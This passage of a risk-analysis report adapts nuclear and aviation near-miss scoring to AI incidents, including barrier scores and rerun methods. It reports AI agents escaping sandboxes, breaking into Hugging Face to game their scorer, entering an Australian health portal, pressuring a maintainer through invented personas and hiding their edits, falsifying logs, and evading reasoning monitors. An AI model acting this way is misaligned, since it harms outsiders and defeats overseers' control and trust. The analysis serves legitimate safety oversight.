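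The procedure estimates future risk, but an analyst could adapt it to a near-miss the way the NRC adapts its plant models. The number of attempts becomes one, every stage that succeeded gets a probability of 1, and only the missing stages need estimates. Suppose an AI agent has obtained a working password at an electricity company before someone stops it. These are invented estimates for what remained:

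| Missing step | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains administrator rights | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Security staff do not notice in time | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The agent keeps control for a day after they try to remove it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.8%. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the simulated 90% range runs from about 0.1% to 5%. But the errors may well be correlated, since experts who underrate the agent at one stage will probably underrate it at the others. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the range widens to between 0.04% and 16%.

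*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists two tools for handling such links. Bayesian networks map how one step affects another, and copulas describe how uncertain quantities vary together. Someone still has to estimate the strength of each link from little data.

Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is good evidence that he read carefully and knew the field, though the test involved one person and three numbers. It cannot show that the nine genuine estimates were right. The team acknowledges there is too little data on harm from AI to check such models against reality.

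The models' results also depend on how finely the analyst divides the path. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed path will inevitably leave out some of the ways an attack could succeed. An expert who judges only whether the attacker would get in may be allowing for those other ways without listing them. Nuclear analysts also face the problem of missing sequences, but they have fifty years of event reports to reveal the gaps.

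Murray and colleagues describe an alternative by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who place likelihoods in bands that span orders of magnitude. This loses detail but may better reflect how much the experts know.

### Rerunning the situation

A developer can sometimes put an AI model back in the same position and see what it does. An airline can't do this with a pilot, because the pilot would remember the first attempt. The model's behavior in a near-miss may therefore be easier to score than a pilot's.

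The developer saves or reconstructs the state just before the critical moment, runs the model from there to the end many times in simulation, and counts how many runs end badly. *RESCUE* (2026) applies this idea to robots to find out whether an alarm is worth acting on. It saves the complete state of the robot and its software at regular points, then runs several branches from one saved state for each possible response. Running half of the branches without an AI safeguard could similarly measure how much the safeguard contributes.

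*RESCUE* includes two useful precautions. Before trusting any branch, the researchers turn off all randomness and check that the restored robot repeats the original run exactly. Because they run only a few branches, they also report a cautious lower estimate of the chance of success instead of the raw fraction of branches that succeeded. For a near-miss, the cautious figure would be an upper estimate of the chance of harm.

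In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a result of roughly this kind, although it built a new scenario instead of replaying one event. It placed models in a simulated security test and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack (hiding malicious code in software that other people install) on software outside the test's limits. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

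These rates are for completed attacks in a simulation, which fall short of severe harm. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, whereas a person might have refused.

The percentages are less exact than they look. For example, they would be consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs per model. With that many runs, the true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol could be from about 1% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 could have a true rate of up to 6% and still show no attacks.

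A rate also applies only to the situation in which it was measured. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports figures from a different simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model looked less than half as dangerous as the older one in this simulation, although it had looked more than four times as dangerous in the other. An analyst who used a rate from the wrong simulation could rank two events in the wrong order.

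### What clean runs can and cannot rule out

Even if every rerun ends well, the true rate of bad endings may be well above zero. If each run has probability p of ending badly, the chance that n independent runs all end well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest plausible rate, roughly 3/n.

| Runs with no bad ending | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
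| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The last row is the NRC's threshold for a precursor. In another AISI test, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, and three million would cost about $500 million.

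In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a dangerous answer, rather than only recording whether it does. The largest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they can forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. The method resembles the extrapolation from near-crashes to crashes and has a similar weakness, because future queries have to resemble the tested ones. It is better suited to estimating how often a dangerous situation will arise than how a particular near-miss might have ended.

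The choice of starting point matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose an agent reaches a particular decision in one run out of 20, and then attacks four times out of five. Restarting from the beginning gives a score of 4%, while restarting from the decision gives 80%. The NRC treats whatever went wrong as certain, which favours restarting from the decision.

Experiments on real transcripts show that the estimate can vary widely with the conditions tested. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits into a record of one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, misbehaving during a test. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Kumari describes a different incident in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When that incident was replayed from one chosen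 point, the same model attacked in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%.

Reruns can also show that a model is less reliably restrained than a single transcript suggests. Another Anthropic model broke off an attack after recognising that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on attacking. Anthropic concludes that the good ending may have been luck.

But the rest of the world is harder to rerun than the agent. Anthropic used a second model to simulate the responses of outside computers, and it cautions that these may have been unrealistic. A rerun can estimate what the agent would have tried next, but whether a bank's security team would have caught it needs a separate estimate.

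### A barrier score for AI

The European aviation scheme offers a quicker method. The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the event and counts the barriers that remained. An AI version needs its own list of barriers. The seven below are illustrative, and nobody has tested them or agreed on their weights.

| | Barrier | Example | Evidence that it would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permissions | The agent's account cannot open a file | Access settings at the time |
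| 2 | The model's own restraint | The model declines, or stops by itself | Reruns from the same point |
| 3 | Isolation | The test machine has no route to the internet | Attempts to get out |
| 4 | Automated monitoring | A program detects the action and blocks it | Trials with planted attacks |
| 5 | Human intervention | An engineer stops the run | Records of who was watching, and how fast they could act |
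| 6 | The target's defences | An outside company shuts the intruder out | The company's logs, if it shares them |
| 7 | Limited consequences | The stolen file is useless without a key | An assessment of what was at stake |

Several of these match the obstacles that AISI lists between a successful test and a real attack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an attacker would have to deal with the developer's safeguards and monitoring, get into the network, and avoid or outpace the defenders.

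Suppose that an agent tries to copy its own weights to an outside server, and that each remaining barrier makes success ten times less likely. The score then depends on how far it got:

| What stopped the agent | Barriers left, including that one | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Its account could not open the weights | Permissions, isolation, monitoring, human intervention | 10⁻⁴ |
| It could open them, but the network blocked the transfer | Isolation, monitoring, human intervention | 10⁻³ |
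| The transfer began, but a monitor cut the connection | Monitoring, human intervention | 10⁻² |
| The monitor missed it, but an engineer noticed the traffic | Human intervention | 10⁻¹ |

The model's restraint doesn't count in any row, because it had already failed when the agent tried. The target's defences don't count either, because the outside server would accept the file. Limited consequences are also excluded, because a complete copy is the end state.

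An analyst could produce such a score in an hour from good logs. Its main weakness is that the factor of ten is a convention, as it is in aviation, but measurements can replace it where they exist. If trials show that the monitor misses one planted transfer in 50, the analyst can use 0.02 for that barrier. If the model's own restraint is still a barrier, the analyst can estimate its failure rate from reruns, and ask experts only about the other barriers.

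Deciding whether a barrier was really there can be difficult. A written warning to the model, for example, looks like a barrier but has unpredictable effects. In its October reruns, AISI told Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In Anthropic's reruns of its own incident, one unambiguous line stating that a server was on the public internet reduced the original form of attack to zero, but in 22% of the runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

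### What makes AI harder to score than a reactor

A diesel generator that fails one time in 30 this year will probably fail about as often next year, but AI safeguards can lose their value within one generation of models. On the Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A rating of the network's defences based on the first result would have been far too high a few months later.

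The test has limits because nobody was defending the network and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

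Developers can at least reuse logged episodes instead of starting again with every model. *agent-risk* (2026) proposes replaying these episodes after an agent changes. Where the new version would have taken the same actions, the recorded outcome still applies, so the developer has to run only a sample of the others. The method then gives an upper limit on the new version's rate of harm if the episodes are independent and equally likely to end badly. The assumption of equal likelihood is doubtful because real tasks differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

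Attackers also make the chance harder to estimate because, unlike pumps, they look for the weakest barrier. An AI agent that keeps trying to finish its task may do the same. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and an attacker can make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 63%. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to score the attempt that happened or the campaign it belonged to.

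AI safeguards are also unusually likely to fail together. Developers use AI models to monitor other AI models, and the two may share a blind spot. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the worst of the company's incidents. The reasoning included the false claim that the whole environment was a simulation, which defeated both the model's restraint and the monitoring. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour reliably, so a differently built monitor can still work when the model's restraint fails.

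Human checks can depend on the same weak point as automated ones. In the stolen-weights example, suppose engineers look at the traffic only when the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor fails, they won't look, so the second row's score should be 10⁻² instead of 10⁻³. The search for past near-misses can have the same problem. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The results could be missing any kind of misbehaviour that Claude tends to excuse.

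Reasoning monitors may become less useful over time. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade them when testers told the models to try. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this than its predecessor in some tests.

Models may also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, which AISI named as the main limitation of its supply-chain result. A model might behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it expects no one to be harmed. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. That figure may therefore overstate how often they would act harmfully in a real environment.

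Tests that find no failures are not much more reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model appeared only after staff began using it under monitoring. Anthropic had reviewed the model for 24 hours before that wider use, which was too short to test long tasks on a network.

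AI analysts have no equivalent of the NRC's plant models, because developers' safeguards differ, change often and are partly secret. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that building such a model would help even before anyone added numbers, because the work exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence.

### Would a rough order of magnitude be enough?

The usual reply to these difficulties is that an analyst choosing what to investigate needs only a ranking. A ranking can survive tenfold errors in the scores, but the errors in AI scores will probably be larger. Suppose the scores have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 100 of the truth, with independent errors:

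| Ratio of the two scores | Chance that the ranking is right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

This supports the reply for events that are far apart. It is also a reason to use broad bands rather than exact figures, since a difference of one band means little.

However, the calculation assumes that errors affect all events equally, and some of the errors described above do not. Ignoring shared causes makes events look less dangerous than they were when AI monitors were the main protection, and using old test results does the same when the main protection was the target's defences. As with events at a single reactor, the ranking is more reliable among events of the same type. For the agent that tried to copy its weights, an analyst could safely give the transfer that an engineer happened to notice priority for investigation over the one that a permission setting refused.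 Two cases in neighbouring rows would be nearly tied.

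## What scores would the AI incidents of 2026 receive?

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 left enough published evidence to try out a barrier score. The scores below are this report's own illustrations, and no regulator or developer has endorsed them.

None of the three end states suggested for AI fits all the incidents, so these examples use a broader one, in which at least 1,000 people outside the organisation running the agent lose control of their computers or private records. On the published evidence, none of the incidents reached this end state. As in the stolen-weights example, each remaining barrier divides the score by ten. Barriers that the testers switched off count as failed. The model's restraint counts as a remaining barrier only if the agent stopped without being forced to, or if there is reason to think it would have refused to do anything worse.

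### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could attack software. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they got out on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of its machines, took passwords and keys for its live systems, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also drafted a change to its private source code, but the draft never went into use.

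Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which tests AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They aimed to learn from Hugging Face's files how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

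OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. On 27 June an alarm revealed agents scanning the company's research network, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator rights over a shared internal service, and they took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet a day later. The alarm that led OpenAI to discover the break-in came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

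Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the agents had already stopped running at the start of 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face's defences are therefore the only barrier that clearly worked, which gives a high score of 10⁻¹.

The low score, 10⁻², is also partly based on the agents' restraint. The two scores differ on whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face's users if they had kept their access for longer. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, says that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents lost interest in Hugging Face partly because the attack was finding nothing useful about the scorer. But they found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the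 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when it began, more than 90% joined in anyway. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse. The high score seems better supported, because the agents' scruples had already failed to stop them once.

OpenAI later tested what would have happened with the instructions and software that surround its public coding product. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Dividing by ten may therefore greatly understate the effect of that safeguard, but the score here doesn't count it because it wasn't in use in July.

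The June alarm would have scored almost as high as the break-in. Staff had looked at the agents' activity and let it continue, so the only two barriers left were isolation and the defences of whatever the agents might attack, which gives a score of 10⁻². But another OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month earlier. If isolation is no longer counted as a barrier, the score rises to 10⁻¹, the same as the high score for the break-in two weeks later. This judgement uses hindsight, although it relies only on facts that somebody at OpenAI had at the time. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know in early July that the agents had set up a way to exchange messages.

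Agents also gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, as late as 19 July. That doesn't affect the score, because the end state covers only outsiders.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes figures about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

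OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another agency and failed. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions. It read parts of some internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or gave itself lasting access. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* cites the deputy prime minister as saying that the portal held combined statistics and no individual patients' records.

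Nobody knew the agent was there, so nobody stopped it. OpenAI had identified the episode by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, it told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, in an email to a public inbox. Staff first looked at the email the next day, 84 days after the break-in. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted at a parliamentary hearing in October that the company should have told those affected much sooner.

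Permissions, monitoring and human intervention had all failed, and the agent wasn't isolated, since it could reach public websites. Three barriers might still count. The agent stopped on its own, the portal held no patient records, and the agency's other systems had their own defences. Counting the first two gives a high score of 10⁻², and adding the third gives a low score of 10⁻³.

Which of the scores is right depends on whether the defences behind the portal would have held. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). That is reassuring about the outcome but is weak evidence about the defences, because the agent apparently never tried to get past them.

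Even the high score may be too low, because both scores credit the agent with restraint. It may have stopped because it had the figures it needed, which would be luck. Without the credit for restraint, both scores would be ten times higher.

The score also covers only one morning. The weakness in the portal was a degraded condition and would need its own score, because any attacker could have exploited it until the agency fixed it. For at least 30 days, OpenAI knew about the weakness and the agency didn't. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the usual time between a vulnerability being detected and being exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

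### The 122 test runs at AISI

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to test the models at their most capable. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the exercise, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

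In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project, software that anyone may use and suggest changes to. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says some actions had limited effects.

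An analyst shouldn't score the 19 actions separately. AISI explains that they were not separate incidents, and that most came from one agent's sustained effort. The attempt on the open-source project needs only one score. If each action got 10⁻¹, the total would be 1.9, as if the agents had caused nearly two catastrophes.

The maintainer's refusal counts as a barrier, under the target's defences. Isolation doesn't count, because AISI had left internet access open. The model's restraint doesn't count either, because the agent persisted after the challenge. Monitoring and human intervention together count as at most one barrier, because the staff acted only after the alarm.

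Counting only the maintainer gives the high score, 10⁻¹. Counting the alarm as well gives the low score, 10⁻². The choice between them depends on whether the alarm would have come in time if the maintainer had accepted the code. The evidence favours the high score. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before the alarm, and AISI had designed its monitoring for general security, not to watch the exercise as it ran. AISI also writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

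Both scores assume that the project had at least 1,000 users, but AISI says only that it was publicly used. If just a few dozen people used it, the code could not have reached the end state directly, and the scores would be far lower.

### How the rankings differ

The table shows what each barrier contributed.

| Barrier | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | AISI runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Failed | Failed | The maintainer's approval, counted below |
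| The model's own restraint | Failed, but might have prevented something worse | The agent went no further | Failed |
| Isolation | Failed | Absent | Left open on purpose |
| Automated monitoring | Failed | Failed | Worked, perhaps too late |
| Human intervention | Failed | Failed | Worked once the alarm sounded |
| The target's defences | Worked after two days | Failed at the portal, untested behind it | Worked |
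| Limited consequences | None | Worked | None, if the project had many users |
| **High score** | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| **Low score** | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |

These scores measure potential harm because all three use the same severe end state. Ranking the incidents by actual harm or press attention gives a different order.

| Incident | Potential harm | Actual harm | Press attention |
|---|---|---|---|
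| Hugging Face | Joint first | First | First |
| Medicare portal | Third | Second | Second |
| AISI runs | Joint first | Third | Third |

The ranking by actual harm is fairly clear. Hugging Face lost private code, data and credentials, an outsider read non-public files on the Medicare portal, and AISI found no harm. The ranking by press attention is only an impression, not based on a count of articles. Cyprus Mail calls the Medicare break-in one of the highest-profile incidents of its kind outside the United States. Scientific American, among others, covered AISI's incident, but it probably got less coverage than the other two.

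AISI's incident moves from last place to joint first when incidents are scored by potential harm instead of actual harm, because one person's refusal kept it from becoming much more serious. The Medicare incident drops. Albanese expressed "extreme concern" about it in September but was calling it minor by November. By then he had accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, including a new AI regulator and possible criminal penalties.

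That response may be proportionate. The incident showed that an agent could enter a government system and that neither its developer nor its target would notice for weeks, and the next agent might enter a more sensitive system. The score measures how close one event came to severe harm, so it gives little weight to what the event revealed about other possible events.

The ranking would be the same if each barrier divided the score by three or by a hundred instead of ten, because Hugging Face and AISI have the same number of barriers and Medicare has one more. But the ranking does depend on which barriers count. If the Medicare agent's restraint gets no credit, all three incidents tie. Even if the tenfold gap is right, the error assumed earlier for AI scores leaves only a 72% chance that the order is correct.

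The scores are even less reliable as probabilities. A score of 10⁻¹ would mean that one in ten such incidents ends in severe harm to outsiders, but there have been too few incidents to test that.

### What a reporting form would have to ask

METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. According to The Decoder, it also wants them to find out whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Assigning a barrier score requires most of these facts and some others. The right-hand column gives the question each fact would help answer.

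| Fact to report | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Whether each safeguard was on, off or absent, and whether it worked, failed or was never tested | How many barriers count? |
| What stopped the agent, and the exact time of each alarm and refusal | Would AISI's alarm have come before anyone installed the code? |
| Which other systems the agent could have reached | Were patient records reachable from the Medicare portal? |
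| What the agent does in reruns from just before it stopped | Would the agents have attacked Hugging Face's users? |
| How many people rely on the target | Could the open-source project have spread the code to 1,000 people? |
| Which safeguards rely on the same alarm, software or staff | Do two barriers count as one? |
| Whether the agent could alter its own records | Are the other answers reliable? |

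Reruns could narrow the range most for the Hugging Face incident. Suppose OpenAI reran the agents 300 times from the moment before they lost access, with a simulated Hugging Face that didn't cut them off. If they never attacked its users, the highest plausible rate of such attacks would be 1%. Multiplying by 0.1 for Hugging Face's defences gives a score of at most 10⁻³, below the low reading. If they attacked users in half the runs, the score would be 5 × 10⁻², near the high reading.

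But outsiders couldn't run that experiment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the research model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI had stopped running the model on 25 July, which was a sensible precaution. It kept copies in restricted storage, so a regulator could still ask for reruns under strict controls.

The records may also be unreliable. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of what they did, apparently as small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. A form should therefore have fields for where the developer kept its logs and whether the agents could reach them.

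The independent investigation also left out how well the safeguards worked and how far the break-in went. Most of the evidence for the Hugging Face score therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in its safeguards looking effective.

A developer can't complete the whole form. OpenAI can rerun the agent that entered the Medicare portal, but only the Australian authorities can find out what lay behind the portal. Australia plans to require AI companies to immediately report cyber incidents and misbehaviour by their models, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. To score those reports, its new regulator would also need the owner of the system the agent entered to describe the remaining defences.

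## What can a weighted total be used for?

A regulator that scores incidents, such as the one Australia plans, could use the scores to choose which event to investigate first, decide what to report to the government, follow a trend, or judge a company or itself against a target. Each use in this list needs more accurate scores than the one before.

### From triage to targets

An airline that uses ERC colours to choose its next investigation needs only a rough ranking, and mistakes do fairly little harm. If an analyst scores an event too high, investigators waste a few days. If the score is too low, the report stays in the database, where a later event may draw attention to it. The ERCS colours help national authorities in the same way. The European Commission treats even green events as data for deeper analysis, because they may prove more dangerous in combination with others.

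Scores used to decide what to report to the government must be accurate near the reporting threshold. By law, the NRC tells Congress each year about "abnormal occurrences", which are unplanned events that it considers significant for public health or safety. One criterion is a score of 10⁻³ or more. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for fiscal year 2025, published in June 2026, describes nine events, none of them at a nuclear power plant. Four were medical errors. In another, a radioactive inspection device went missing overnight from a radiographer's vehicle.

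Suppose, as before, that a reactor score has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth. An event whose true probability is a third of the threshold would then score above the threshold about one time in five, and an event whose true probability is three times the threshold would score below it just as often.

The threshold for an abnormal occurrence also depends on whether the operator was to blame. The NRC treats any red inspection finding as an abnormal occurrence, and red starts at 10⁻⁴. A fault that scores 3 × 10⁻⁴ therefore meets a criterion if inspectors trace it to the operator's poor performance, but the same score from an ASP analysis doesn't.

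A regulator can use a weighted total to follow a trend only if scoring stays consistent for years and there are enough events to distinguish a real change from chance. Setting a target for the total has the same requirements, and it also gives people a reason to influence the scores.

The NRC's own target is to have no significant precursors, which are events that score 10⁻³ or more, and no more than one significant adverse trend in the industry's safety. Four events have scored that high since 1990, about one every nine years. At that rate, the NRC would meet the first half of its target in 89% of years. If such events became twice as common, it would still do so in 80%. A year without a significant precursor is therefore very weak evidence that the agency is doing well.

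The EU is more cautious in the Single European Sky performance scheme, which covers air traffic control. According to the European Commission, the scheme monitored two safety rates each year from 2020 to 2024, one for runway incursions and one for aircraft that came closer together than the rules allow. Both included only events "with a safety impact", which makes them closer to filtered counts than to weighted totals. The Commission wanted the ERCS to apply from 2021 so that countries would assess these events in the same way, but national authorities didn't have to use it until 2023. A trend over the five years may therefore partly reflect a change of method.

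Judging a single company is harder still, because it has fewer events than a whole industry. According to the NRC, the South Texas plant had three precursors in 2024, after only one in its earlier history. If the country had 47 equally safe plants with two reactors each, and together they averaged 7.4 precursors a year, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one plant would have three or more in a single year at some point in a decade. South Texas may have had a real problem, but the number of precursors alone isn't enough to show that.

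### How long a trend takes to detect

Suppose that the rate of some kind of event changes from λ₁ to λ₂ a year, and an analyst compares the T years before the change with the T years after it. The analyst uses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, counting changes in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change. The time needed on each side is approximately

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

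The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. If the rate halves, the formula simplifies to T = 47/λ₁, so the analyst needs about 47 events in the first period, however long that takes.

| Events counted | Rate a year | Years needed on each side to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| All precursors, 2015 to 2024 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Precursors scoring 10⁻⁴ or more, 2015 to 2024 | 0.2 | 235 |
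| Precursors scoring 10⁻³ or more, 1990 to 2024 | 0.11 | 410 |

A doubling takes half as long to detect, about three years for all precursors but still more than a century for those scoring 10⁻⁴ or more.

A weighted total uses every precursor, so we might expect it to behave like the first row. But two events account for about 65% of the decade's total. To see how much this matters, we can calculate how many equally weighted events would make the total equally unpredictable:

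effective number of events = (sum of the scores)² / (sum of the squared scores)

If all 74 scores were equal, the effective number of events would be 74. If two events split 65% of the total equally and the other 72 split the rest equally, the effective number is 4.7, and any inequality within either group lowers it. The total therefore behaves as if it came from fewer than five events in ten years. Detecting a halving of the risk would take at least a century of data before the change and another century after it.

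Weighting makes the total a better measure of danger but much less useful for detecting change. A plain count can reveal a change within several years, but the change may be in events that hardly matter.

This further weakens the NRC's inference from its flat trends that its oversight remains effective. If the rate of precursors had risen by half between the first five years of the decade and the last five, a comparison of the two halves would have missed the increase about 60% of the time. The same comparison could never have found a significant change in the events that scored 10⁻⁴ or more, because there were only two, and two events fall in the same half of a decade half the time by chance. The NRC fits a trend across individual years, which is somewhat more sensitive, but no method can detect much from two events.

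The data make a very large rise in the number of precursors unlikely. They don't show that oversight prevented one, since the rate might have stayed flat under weaker oversight. The recent run of diesel generator failures deserves an engineering explanation whether or not it ever reaches statistical significance.

### How the total can move when the danger doesn't

Better detection raises a weighted total. At least two of the nine abnormal occurrences in the fiscal 2025 report happened in 2023. In one, a hospital gave radioactive iodine to a pregnant patient whose pregnancy test two days earlier had been negative. The hospital reported the event within weeks, but the NRC didn't recognise it as a possible abnormal occurrence until July 2025. The agency has since arranged to check its database more often. If the checks work, future reports may contain more events even if hospitals are no more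 dangerous.

Weaker detection lowers the total, which looks like an improvement in safety. About half of the precursors from 2015 to 2024 came from inspection findings. According to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, which covers April to September 2025, the staff proposed changes that would concentrate inspection on more serious matters. A presidential order had also directed the agency to "reduce unnecessary burdens" in its oversight of reactors. The changes may be a sensible use of inspectors' time, but inspectors don't always know at first which faults are serious, and the total leaves out any fault that nobody examines.

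A change in the operating rules could also lower the total, because ASP analysts can dismiss an outage shorter than those rules allow. The NRC now lets many plants temporarily extend some of these time limits, to as much as 30 days, if a calculation of the plant's current risk supports it. By September 2025 it had approved 65 of 71 applications, each for one reactor. If analysts screen events against the longer limits, they could dismiss outages they would once have scored.

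Changes to the plant models have similar effects. The NRC's models didn't include high winds until 2020. Without its hurricane path, the relief valve fault at South Texas would have fallen below the precursor threshold on its own, although the overlapping outages would still have taken the total above it. A comparison of 2024 with 2014 would therefore reflect differences in the models as well as in the events.

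Operators also have a reason to argue scores down, and they sometimes have good arguments. When a diesel generator failed in 2023 at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the NRC provisionally counted one precursor for each of the two reactors, based on a preliminary inspection finding. After reviewing the operator's evaluation, the agency decided that no failing by the operator had caused the breakdown, and it kept only a minor violation. Both precursors would have disappeared if the total had depended on inspection findings alone. But the generator would not have worked in an emergency even if the operator was not at fault, and the NRC then scored the failure separately, without considering blame. It got 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other.

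### Safeguards and what they cost

Sequoyah is a good argument for independent scoring, although someone has to pay for a second group of analysts, who know less about the plant than its operator does. The NRC's arrangement is only partly independent. The ASP program is separate from licensing, but the NRC also uses it to assess whether its own oversight works, so the agency is judged by scores it calculates itself. It misses its target if an event scores 1.1 × 10⁻³ but not if the event scores 9 × 10⁻⁴, although no analyst can reliably tell the two apart. The published scores contain no evidence that the NRC has shaded a result for this reason, but using an outside body would remove the temptation.

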